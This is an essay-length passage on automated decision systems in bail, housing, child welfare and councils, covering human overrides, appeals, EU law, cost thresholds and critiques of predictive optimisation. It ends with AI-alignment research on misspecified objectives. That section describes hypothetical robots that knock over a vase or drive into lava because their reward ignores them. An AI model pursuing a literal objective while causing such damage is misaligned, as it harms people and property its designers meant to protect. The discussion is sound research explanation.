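The interviews show how landlords explain their decisions, which may differ from how they make them, and two metropolitan areas can't represent the whole country. But an exception would have to be defined before anyone applies, whichever landlords were interviewed. Such exceptions will most benefit people whose misfortunes are common and well documented, while those with unusual misfortunes will still need someone to hear their case.

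### Overriding the result

Pretrial officers prepare a report on each defendant for the judge, and in some places they can disagree with the risk tool's recommendation. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with such tools, 48 of them in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same one. The officer adds up points for each risk factor to get a risk level, then uses a chart to find the recommendation for that level and type of charge. An officer who disagrees enters a different recommendation and writes a short justification.

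Under state guidelines, Virginia's officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations, but this limit doesn't show how often they actually do so. One officer refused on principle to override the tool, while another overrode it so often that the state questioned him. For comparison, Dutch probation officers' judgements differed from OxRec's ratings in 22% of cases.

Any official count would also miss the informal methods. Some officers leave the recommendation unchanged but write a note that steers the judge toward the opposite decision. One officer told Riley that he would change the answers about employment or drug use when a defendant was close to a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation changed. Sometimes he kept the new answers. In a place without a formal override policy, the head of pretrial services built a good relationship with the judges, partly by bringing cake to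 their meetings. She also got her supervisors' written accounts of defendants into the court papers.

The officers' reasons varied:

- One recommended jail for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released.
- Another wanted extra conditions for a man accused of arson who had no criminal record, on the grounds that the agency knew too little about him.
- A third opposed bail for people accused of sexual offences against children because of how a release would look.
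- A fourth said no to bail in rape cases so that the judge would have to overrule him and nobody could blame his agency afterwards.

The first officer had a purpose that the tool ignores, but American courts mostly consider whether a defendant will endanger the public or miss court, so it isn't clear that she was entitled to pursue it. Another officer with the same concern might have recommended release with drug counselling. The last two officers were protecting themselves. Overrides allow people to bring their own purposes into the decision, and some of those purposes are worse than the tool's objective.

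Overrides have a better record in child welfare, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a faulty tool miscalculated some inputs to its risk score. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the workers could look up the family's true history and took it into account. After the tool was introduced, a larger share of the families they chose to investigate later received services. That outcome is a proxy, since the same agency helps decide who gets services. The workers also had long training and direct access to the data, as the summary's writers stress.

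These conditions explain much of the difference. The call workers could check the score against a separate source of facts. Virginia's officers often had only a jail interview, and sometimes not even that. Some officers suspected that jail staff reported defendants as having refused interviews just to avoid the trouble of arranging them. The judge might then hold the missing score against the defendant.

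### Noise and bias

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against this kind of freedom. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. An algorithm removes this variation because it returns the same score whenever it is given the same inputs, but every override can bring some back. Riley found an example within one Virginia agency, where one officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30 and did not accept odd jobs.

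In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), Sunstein also argues that algorithms can correct consistent mistakes. He draws on research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared New York judges with an algorithm. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk defendants as safe if the charge was minor and low-risk defendants as dangerous if it was serious. Riley's officers describe the same habit when they oppose bail for people with no record because the charge is shocking.

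A judge could answer that a small chance of a terrible crime is worse than a larger chance of a petty one, so the charge may deserve more weight than it gets in a forecast of any rearrest. That is a fair reply from someone who has considered severity, but it doesn't justify an override by an officer whose stated concern is publicity.

Overrides improve accuracy only if people choose them well, because officials can also reverse correct recommendations. If a tool gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations wrong, reversals chosen at random will be right about 20% of the time, but an officer must be right in more than half of her reversals to improve on the tool. Solove and Matsumi (2024) think that algorithms neglect whatever is hard to quantify, but they also warn that people often review algorithmic results badly.

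The measured effects of human overrides differ by setting. In the pretrial research that Riley reviews, risk tools have often done little to reduce the number of people in jail, and any reduction has tended to fade, sometimes within months. Judges' overrides have more often favoured white defendants and gone against Black and Latino ones. In child welfare, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that workers narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation, from the 20 percentage points the algorithm alone would have produced to 9. Human discretion therefore brings back bias with some officials but not others, so an agency has to measure the effect of its own officials' decisions.

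Accuracy is also an unreliable measure of overrides. When the algorithm's target is wrong, judging overrides against it penalises the ones that best serve the algorithm's purpose, such as sending an engineer to the eighty-four-year-old tenant.

### Appeals

An appeal lets the person affected supply the missing facts. Without one, Mary Louis lost a flat when her landlord refused to look at her references. Alkhatib and Bernstein recommend that whoever hears an appeal should have had no part in the original decision and no stake in defending it. They also suggest compensation for lost income and a plain explanation of people's rights.

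People struggle to appeal against a result when they don't know how the system reached it. One proposed solution is to show them the past cases that the model treats as most similar to theirs. YouTube's software once classed some videos by transgender people as sexually explicit and cut off the advertising income from those videos. If YouTube had shown a creator the videos that its model placed closest to hers, and they were all about sex, she could have explained that hers was about gender. In bail cases, such a list would expose other defendants' private information, so a court might have to disguise it.

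Appeals also take time. The Markup reports that an American tenant-screening company has 30 days to answer a dispute about its data. By then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else, in which case a correction helps only with future applications.

Some people with good grounds for an appeal are less likely to make one than others. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that letting students appeal individual grades tends to favour those who are already better off, even if the grading algorithm makes many errors. Research cited by Alkhatib and Bernstein found that women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions. The tenant who apologised for ringing once would probably not have appealed. Cen and Raghavan's proposed right to be an exception would partly avoid this problem, because the decision-maker would have to justify a serious harm before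 anyone complained.

Winning an appeal doesn't correct the rule. Some people won Robodebt appeals at a tribunal, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. Psyche concludes that people should be able to challenge a systematic fault in the algorithm instead of arguing about their own result. That would help people who never appeal, but a single applicant seldom has the data to prove such a fault.

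### The law on human decisions

Governments covering most of the world's population have endorsed some right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*, a conference paper on these proposals. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that such a right has a sound basis. He considers four possible grounds for it, limiting himself to decisions by the state:

1. People might be more accurate across the whole population.
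2. The individual has an interest in taking part and in hearing reasons.
3. Machine decisions may be insufficiently reasoned or individual.
4. Automation may have harmful effects on society, such as shifts in power.

Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. He also thinks human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to, because people design every system, and that the dispute is about when people get involved. Insisting on human decisions can also lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective model for locating defective water pipes, and the people who then chose where to look found far fewer.

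An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, when she applied for housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Her case supports having someone available to correct bad data, but it doesn't show that a person should make every decision from the start.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include due process, privacy and equality. Calibration in the narrow sense would offer little protection, since a tool can be perfectly calibrated for missed court dates and still predict flight poorly. Huq also says the state should not use machines where no measurable quantity captures what matters, or where the decision involves moral judgement. If followed, those two limits would rule out many of the uses people complain about, and would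 protect people more than calibration does.

European law goes further than Huq would. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

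European data protection authorities have advised that organizations can't get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve every result as a token gesture. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* says there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review. That is a little too strong, given these criteria, but the advice sets no standard for how often reviewers should catch mistakes.

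The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the bureau could say it had decided nothing. SafeRent made an argument similar to SCHUFA's in Massachusetts.

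*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the personal data to reach its result. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling gives people better grounds for an appeal, though a clear explanation doesn't make the score's target any more appropriate.

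In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the change. It would have kept the right to human intervention, so it mainly concerned how freely companies may automate decisions.

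### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer looks at one case at a time, which is enough to notice a wrong date of birth, a power cut in a flat with an electric heater, or a psychosis that the form has no field for. These facts reveal the mistake, but she must look for them and have the power to act on them.

If an error moves everyone's score in the same direction, no single case looks odd. For example, the outdated tool still predicts a warrant for 12.1% of defendants, although text reminders have cut the true rate to 9.7%. An officer who follows 100 defendants will see about 10 warrants instead of the predicted 12. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 3, so she has no reason to suspect an error. Over 10,000 defendants, the difference is 240 warrants and the typical effect of chance is only 30. Someone analyzing all those cases in a spreadsheet could quickly find an error that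 a careful officer might miss for her whole career. Dutch probation officers used OxRec for seven years without noticing that two of its formulas were swapped.

Errors in people's favour are hard to find as well, because nobody appeals against a loan or a place on the same-day list.

The question a reviewer has to answer determines whether she can catch a misspecified objective. If she checks whether Ray, the man who missed his bus, has the right number of points, she will find that he does. If she asks what jailing him would prevent, she will probably recommend release. But the tool will give the next such defendant the same points, and she will have to override it again. A limit on overrides, such as Virginia's 15%, is suitable only if bad recommendations are rare. If the objective makes 30% of recommendations bad, an officer who obeys the limit and never makes a mistake will still let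 half of the bad ones through.

Dispatchers' overrides could be more useful together than individually. If they kept sending engineers to elderly tenants with low scores and recorded why, the council could use the log to find what repeat calls fail to measure. An officer who quietly changes an answer on the form to get the result she wants leaves no such evidence.

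## Correcting the target and the cost of errors

Overrides and appeals can help individual tenants, but the boiler model will keep predicting repeat calls until someone changes its objective. To do that, the people responsible have to state what the decision is for, choose a target closer to that purpose and start recording it. They also have to decide how bad each kind of error is and test whether the new decisions help. Little of this work is programming. For example, the researchers who found the fault in the American care-management software corrected much of it by changing only what the model predicted.

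### Who settles the purpose

The council would begin by writing down what same-day visits are for. It could start with "preventing serious harm from cold", but it would also have to decide whether a baby takes priority over a healthy adult, and how much overtime it will pay. These decisions require discussion rather than data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends discussing goals before anyone looks at the records. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed usually worked in the reverse order.

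Whether a specification treats a purpose as the goal to maximise or as a requirement to meet matters even when everyone agrees on the values. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) compares two ways of providing transport in a city. In one, a private company maximises profit under a contract that requires a minimum level of service in poor neighbourhoods. In the other, a public agency maximises access within a fixed budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but the company has no reason to provide more than the minimum service, while the agency has a reason to keep improving access until its budget runs out.

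In a council, this choice belongs to the elected councillors, within any purpose set by statute. Unelected data scientists can advise them on what each option would cost and how well a model could predict it. A private landlord has more freedom, although discrimination law restricts it.

In practice, the supplier often chooses the target. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that government agencies often buy decision systems without realising that they are letting the developers make policy. A council could avoid this by naming the target in the contract and requiring its approval for any change.

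### Need or benefit

A forecast of harm from cold, the obvious new target, identifies the tenants in most danger, who may not be the ones a quick visit would help most. Suppose one tenant is already ill, and has a 30% chance of going to hospital if she waits and a 25% chance if an engineer comes today. Another has a 20% chance if he waits and a 2% chance if the engineer comes today. She is in greater danger, but a visit today would reduce her risk by only 5 percentage points and his by 18.

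The two rankings can also differ in real programmes. In an American scheme that Liu and colleagues describe, a model predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefit, and those with the longest predicted claims had to attend employment and training services. A 2003 study by Black and colleagues improved the predictions but found the predicted claim lengths were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

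Helping the worst-off first can still be right for moral reasons. Liu and colleagues accept this, but want organisations to defend such a policy on moral grounds and not assume it is also the most efficient. Benefit is also much harder to predict than harm, as in the care-management programme, so the council would probably settle for predicting harm, and councillors should know they have made that choice.

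### Recording the new target

Organisations collect most of their data for administration, which is why the council has ten years of telephone logs and no records of harm. Engineers could record the temperature in each flat when they arrive, which would take a minute or two. To find out what happened to tenants, staff would also have to ring some of them afterwards. Calling 500 tenants for ten minutes each would take about 83 hours. The council would have to choose the tenants at random, because a survey that mostly reached people who complain would repeat the original mistake. It would also need legal authority to keep information about tenants' health.

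Old records can mislead even when they contain the right outcome. Wang and colleagues cite a model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital. Doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care more often, and the better care reduced their risk. If dispatchers have always rushed to tenants who use oxygen machines, few of those tenants will have been harmed, and a model could link oxygen machines with lower risk. The council therefore needs to record how long each tenant waited as well as what happened.

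### From costs to a threshold

Even a good forecast of harm doesn't determine when to act. That depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with raising a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has pneumonia, *M* the cost of missing a case and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is better when

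*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 2% chance of pneumonia, 20 are ill. Treating none of them is as bad as 20 × 99 = 1,980 false alarms, while treating them all causes only 980. If the chance were 0.5%, treating none would be as bad as 495 false alarms and treating them all would cause 995, so treating no one would be better.

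The formula can also be used to work out how a given threshold weighs the two errors. If the council kept its 40% threshold for the new target, it would treat a missed emergency as only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary same-day visit. Few councillors would defend that ratio. If they considered a missed emergency 19 times as bad, the threshold would be 5%, and the same-day list might be far too long for the engineers on shift. The council would then have to hire more engineers or admit that its budget sets the threshold. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Juan Perdomo, which found that when resources are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than targeting them better.

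Setting these costs takes almost no money, but someone must have the authority to do it. Doctors know what untreated pneumonia does to people, and engineers know what a wasted visit costs, but this knowledge gives neither group a special right to decide how much inconvenience for some people is acceptable to protect others. The threshold also works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

### Why training on the costs can backfire

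Engineers often train models to treat some errors as more serious than others. For example, they change the loss function so that a missed case of pneumonia counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, expecting the model to learn what matters most. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Misaligned by Design* and found that it made the models worse, even when judged by the same 99-to-1 weights. The study is an economics working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

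The researchers compared two methods. In *weighted training*, the loss function included the cost weights from the start. In *ex post weighting*, they trained the model with an ordinary loss function and adjusted its probabilities afterwards. When there are only two possible answers, this adjustment changes a probability *q* of pneumonia to 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*). A probability of 1% becomes 50%, so choosing the more likely answer after the adjustment has the same effect as applying a 1% threshold to the original probability. If a model could learn everything the images can teach it, both methods would give the same result.

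The first application was diagnosing chest X-rays with deep neural networks. The second was recognising the subject of a photograph in CIFAR, a standard set of test images, using transformers, a more recent type of network. In each experiment, one category had 99 times the weight of any other, and the researchers trained the models five times with each method. They measured the weighted loss, for which lower is better, and the usefulness of the final classifications by the same weights, for which higher is better. These are the averages on images that the models had not trained on:

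| Category with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Reduction in loss | Usefulness, weighted training | Usefulness, ex post weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
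| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss every time. For pneumonia, its worst run (0.755) was better than the best run of weighted training (0.796). The final classifications improved much less, and for two of the lung and heart conditions they did not improve at all, because a better probability changes a classification only if it moves across the cut-off. The adjustment was essential, because models trained without weights and left unadjusted did significantly worse than weighted training.

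Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing training into learning which images are likely to show pneumonia and choosing an answer given what the model has learned. The weights improve the choice but can reduce how much training rewards learning.

Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and a faint mark divides the group into two equal subgroups, one with a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other with a 10% chance. Learning to detect the mark would reduce the model's average loss by 53% with the ordinary loss function that the researchers used, but by only 31% with 99-to-1 weights. Without detecting the mark, the weighted model gives everyone in the group a 99% probability of pneumonia. If it learned to detect the mark, it would give the subgroups 99.9% and 92%. The loss falls by less because the weighted model gives every patient a high probability of pneumonia either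 way.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured the models' performance and did not isolate its cause. According to the paper, weights can also increase the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so weighted training might work better on some problems. Both applications involved many categories, and earlier studies of yes-or-no predictions found much less difference between the methods. The evidence that weighted training does harm is therefore weaker for decisions about bail or boilers.

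Keeping the costs out of training is practical anyway, because if they affect only the threshold, councillors can change them at a meeting without paying anyone to retrain the model. They can also see what they are changing, which is harder when the cost ratio is inside a loss function.

### Testing the decision itself

An accurate forecast of harm doesn't prove that acting on it reduces harm. The council could test this by choosing at random, each week, whether dispatchers use the new list or the old one. Randomising individual tenants would work less well, because both groups would need the same engineers, so each group's results would depend on how the council treated the other. The main expense would be keeping good records. Councillors would have to approve the trial, since some tenants would get whichever list turned out to be worse.

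Results from real systems vary. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University that Liu and colleagues cite, a data-guided advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A non-randomised study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no effect. In another trial, caseworkers had a tool that recommended programmes for unemployed people but largely ignored its recommendations, so retraining the tool would have achieved little unless they began to use it.

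Without a trial, researchers can compare people just above a threshold with people just below it, who should be similar in other ways. They can also compare outcomes before and after a system is introduced, though other things may have changed at the same time. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to take risk scores into account. Alex Albright found that judges became more lenient overall, but that the gains for white defendants with low and moderate scores were 30% and 62% larger than for Black defendants with the same score levels. Testing the scores' accuracy could not have revealed this difference, because it depended on how judges used the scores.

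All these methods need an outcome to compare, and often only proxies are available. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the conclusion holds for several proxies. The council could use hospital admissions, indoor temperatures and follow-up calls. It would be reassuring if all three supported the same conclusion, but less so if they all missed the same people.

A second approach is *sensitivity analysis*, which tests how wrong an assumption about the proxy would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose hospital admissions linked to cold fall from 60 under the old list to 45 under the new one over the same number of weeks. If half of all cases of serious harm lead to an admission, the number of cases fell from 120 to 90. But the remaining harm may mostly affect people who never call an ambulance, so admissions now capture a smaller share of it. That share would have to fall from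 50% to 37.5% for the improvement to disappear, since 45/0.375 = 120. The council can then judge whether so large a fall is likely.

The third approach is to collect better data. This is worth considering when the true outcome, such as a tenant's health, can be measured but is expensive to measure. Better data still can't reveal every crime that never led to an arrest. Collecting more data can also mean more surveillance of the people the system is supposed to help.

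### The case against repairing such systems

Wang and colleagues doubt that repairs like these would be enough for most of the systems now in use. They object to organisations using predictive optimisation to make decisions about individuals, and give the example of an imaginary American state that replaces the minimum driving age with a model of each applicant's accident risk. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so some families move house to get a licence. Teenagers whom the model rejects can't find out why.

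To find real examples, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages from news organisations, universities, companies, charities, governments and data-science competitions. This produced 47 possible cases, from which they chose eight with serious consequences:

- COMPAS, which predicts risk before trial
- the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts child maltreatment
- HireVue, for job performance
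- EAB Navigate, for dropping out of education
- Upstart, for creditworthiness
- Facebook's system for predicting suicide
- Optum ImpactPro, for medical risk
- Velogica, for life insurance

They make seven criticisms of each. Some describe faults that the steps above try to correct: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the target may differ from what matters. People may also learn to manipulate the score. They argue that proper explanations and appeals take enough staff time to undermine the promised savings.

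The other three criticisms are harder to answer by changing the target. The first is that models are often applied to people unlike those in their training data. In some places that use the PSA, the tool for predicting missed court dates and new arrests, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data.

Many social outcomes are also hard to predict at all. COMPAS had access to 137 features, but Dressel and Farid found that a simple model with two features was almost as accurate. They also found that people with little or no experience of criminal justice did as well as COMPAS.

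When groups have different rates of an outcome, a calibrated tool generally can't give them equal rates of false alarms. Suppose a tool scores everyone's risk of reoffending as either 20% or 60%, and a court detains the people who score 60%. In one group of 1,000, half score 60%, so the court detains 200 of the 600 people who would not reoffend. In another group of 1,000, only 100 score 60%, and the court detains 40 of the 760 who would not reoffend. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is about six times as likely to be detained in the first.

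Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all seven criticisms in all eight cases, which makes 56 combinations. In 34 of these, including all seven for the life insurance tool, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, often because it came from a similar system or from their own reasoning. They attribute many of these gaps to companies' secrecy. Secrecy is a good reason to demand evidence from a company, but it doesn't prove that the company's product has the fault.

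*Against Predictive Optimization* concludes that predictive optimisation is *presumptively illegitimate*, meaning that developers and the organisations using their products should have to justify each system, by answering 27 questions, before critics have to prove harm. This presumption can be overcome, and the justification required would depend on the stakes. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday would need very little, far less than a court that uses predictions to jail people, who can't take their case elsewhere.

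### Comparison with the alternatives

One reply is that the alternatives have many of the same faults, including reliance on proxies. Liu and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical predictions usually matched or beat human experts' judgement. If an outcome is hard for a model to predict, it is probably hard for a judge too. The alternative may also be a set of untested, hand-written priorities, as at the American housing authorities that Johnson and Zhang studied.

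Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that hand-written rules can be crude. But they point out that a well-designed formula simple enough to calculate by hand is often about as accurate as machine learning. Rules are also easier to debate in public. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as older people and health workers. Age was a good predictor of who might die, but giving priority to health workers also recognised the risks they had taken for others, which a forecast of deaths would not have included. A lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard is another option, though it suits university places better than bail.

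Another reply is that prediction is sometimes enough. In an example by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella's effect is obvious and carrying it doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem of this kind. Liu and colleagues suggest a possible one, a Los Angeles programme that offers money to people who a model predicts are likely to become homeless. If the money works for nearly everyone at risk, which still has to be established by testing the payments, the main task is to identify those people.

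Kleinberg and colleagues used the example of hip and knee replacements, which do little good if the patient dies soon afterwards. Withholding operations from the riskiest 10% of recipients would have avoided 10,512 futile ones but postponed 38,533 for people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that this would mistakenly postpone almost four operations for each futile one avoided, but their comparison leaves out the lower-risk patients who would have received those operations instead. Their stronger objection is that survival isn't the same as benefit, since patients differ in how much an operation would help them and in what risks they will accept.

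*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022), which discusses tools for predictive justice among other examples, also puts the work of justification on the provider, but without a presumption against a whole class of systems. It treats legitimacy as always provisional. The provider has to convince the people concerned and must actively look for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible.

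The disagreement is smaller than the title *Against Predictive Optimization* suggests. All four of its authors also contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a paper with many authors that sets out how to build and evaluate such systems better. Wang and colleagues list repairs, including tests of a decision's effects and simpler models, and note that each one moves a system away from the kind they criticise. The repairs also remove much of what made the original product attractive, because a council that has to survey tenants, run a trial and hear appeals no longer gets a cheap automatic answer.

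The council therefore has to compare the repaired model with something simpler. Liu and colleagues recommend simple predictions as a standard benchmark because they cost much less to run and often do about as well. In Wisconsin, information about a pupil's school and district was as useful for targeting help as individual risk scores. The council could try a rule that sends an engineer the same day to anyone over seventy-five, anyone with a baby and anyone with a serious illness. If that rule prevented nearly as much harm as the repaired model, the council would have little reason to pay for the model. The eighty-four-year-old tenant would get her visit under the rule, and she could find out in advance that she was entitled to it.

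## Systems that work from the purpose instead of a fixed objective

Even if the council repaired its boiler model in all these ways, the model's objective would still be written in advance, and sooner or later a tenant would report something nobody had considered. People also give each other incomplete instructions, but they mostly get what they wanted because the other person fills the gaps. If a machine could do the same, its designers would not have to foresee every case.

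### Contracts have gaps too

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an algorithm's objective with a contract. Economists call a contract *complete* if it sets out what each side must do and will receive in every situation that could arise. Real contracts are never complete. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the contract mentions neither possibility.

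Contracts have gaps for several reasons, most of which also apply to objectives. The right-hand column shows how four of these reasons apply to the boiler model.

| Why a contract has a gap | Counterpart in the boiler model |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The council did not think of tenants who ring only once because they hate to be a nuisance |
| Covering it would take too much work | Searching ten years of repair reports for signs of harm would have taken months |
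| A court could not check the facts | The logs contain no record of harm for a program to learn from |
| Both sides expect to know more later | The council plans to revise the model next year |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, even with good engineering. This matters most for systems that optimise hard, because they can reduce whatever the objective omits to its lowest possible level.

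Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. One day there is a vase in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid the same way would walk round it, because her contract also has *implied terms*, which courts and custom supply. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

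An extra rule against disturbing things would not solve the problem. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that a machine needs to be able to predict what the people around it would condemn, rather than follow a fixed list of norms.

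That was a conjecture, and in 2018 they had no system that could do it. The approach also works only where people agree. Landlords in the American study of tenant screening had similar moral views about debt but disagreed about what fair treatment requires. Even perfect predictions of their reactions would not determine whether a machine should make an exception for a woman whose debts came from an abusive relationship.

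The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that it can be better to reward a measurable task less when another important task can't be measured. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can produce better teaching. By the same reasoning, a council that can't measure harm might do better to give its call centre no reward for reducing repeat calls.

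### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, but the robot later comes to a field of lava. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that took the function literally would drive straight into it.

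*Inverse reward design* has four steps:

1. List candidates for the true objective and give each a starting probability.
2. For each candidate, calculate how well the robot would do by that candidate's standard if it followed Alice's reward function in the places she had in mind.
3. Raise the probability of candidates that would have made her reward function a good choice, and lower the others.
4. In a new place, choose a route that does acceptably under all the candidates that remain likely.

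The formula for step 3 is

P(*c* | *r*) ∝ P(*c*) × exp(*β* × *V*(*r*, *c*)) / *Z*(*c*).

Here *c* is a candidate, *r* is the reward function that Alice wrote, and P(*c*) is the candidate's starting probability. *V*(*r*, *c*) is the result from step 2. A higher *β* means more trust in Alice to write good reward functions. *Z*(*c*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just because *V* is high for all of them.

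Suppose there are three equally likely candidates. In the first two, dirt is better than grass, but lava is harmless in one and disastrous in the other. In the third, grass is better than dirt. Alice could have written a function that favours either dirt or grass. In training, the right choice for a candidate is worth 1 and the wrong choice is worth 0. If *β* is 3 and she favours dirt, the first two candidates each end up with a probability of 49%, and the third with 2%. Her choice is strong evidence that dirt is better than grass, but it is no evidence about lava, because there was no lava where she expected the robot to work.

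The robot then compares routes by their worst result under any likely candidate. If the route through the lava is worth 10 when lava is harmless and −100 when it is disastrous, and a detour is worth 6 either way, the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training maps had only dirt and grass, but the test maps were about 5% lava. Robots that used the method drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. The method also helped when the robots had no label for lava and relied on 50 numerical readings from each square, because the readings from lava were unlike those from familiar ground.

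Every version did much worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the program labelled some of the lava as a target. A form can misclassify a person in the same way, as when an assessor had to record an amputee as having no foot problems.

### An applicant with a voucher

A hypothetical tenant score shows how the method would apply to a decision about a person. (It does not reconstruct Mary Louis's case, because SafeRent's data are not public.) A company develops the score from records of tenants who all pay their own rent, and recommends rejecting anyone with more than a 10% chance of missing a month's payment. A woman with a housing voucher applies for a $1,600-a-month flat. She would pay $496 of the rent herself and has a 12% chance of missing a payment.

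The company may have wanted to limit missed payments, counting each as a full month's rent, or to limit the money landlords actually lose. For tenants who pay their own rent, both objectives set the limit at an expected loss of 10% × $1,600 = $160. The score would have suited either objective equally well, so the formula doesn't make either one more likely than it was at the start.

The two candidates give different results for the woman with the voucher. If each missed payment counts as a full month's rent, her expected loss is 12% × $1,600 = $192, which is $32 over the limit. If only the landlord's loss matters, it is 12% × $496, or about $60, which is $100 under the limit. If the two candidates are equally likely, her average expected loss is $34 under the limit, so a system that used the average would accept her, while one that used the worst case would reject her.

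Rejecting the woman harms her because of something the company overlooked, whereas a robot that drives round lava harms nobody. The result also depends on what the system compares her with. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper on the method, describes cautious planning that measures each option against a baseline. The calculation above compares her with another applicant who just meets the limit. If the alternative is an empty flat, which loses $1,600 a month, accepting her is better under both candidates.

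The system could help most by flagging the disagreement, so that somebody asks the company what the limit was for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected such questions to be important. Without them, a cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things like a giant pot of gold.

### When the true objective is missing

Inverse reward design can only choose among the candidate objectives someone has listed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that it is unlikely to perform well unless one of these candidates is close to the true objective. If the company also wants to comply with a state law that protects voucher holders, but every candidate concerns only money, the system could reject the woman with high confidence.

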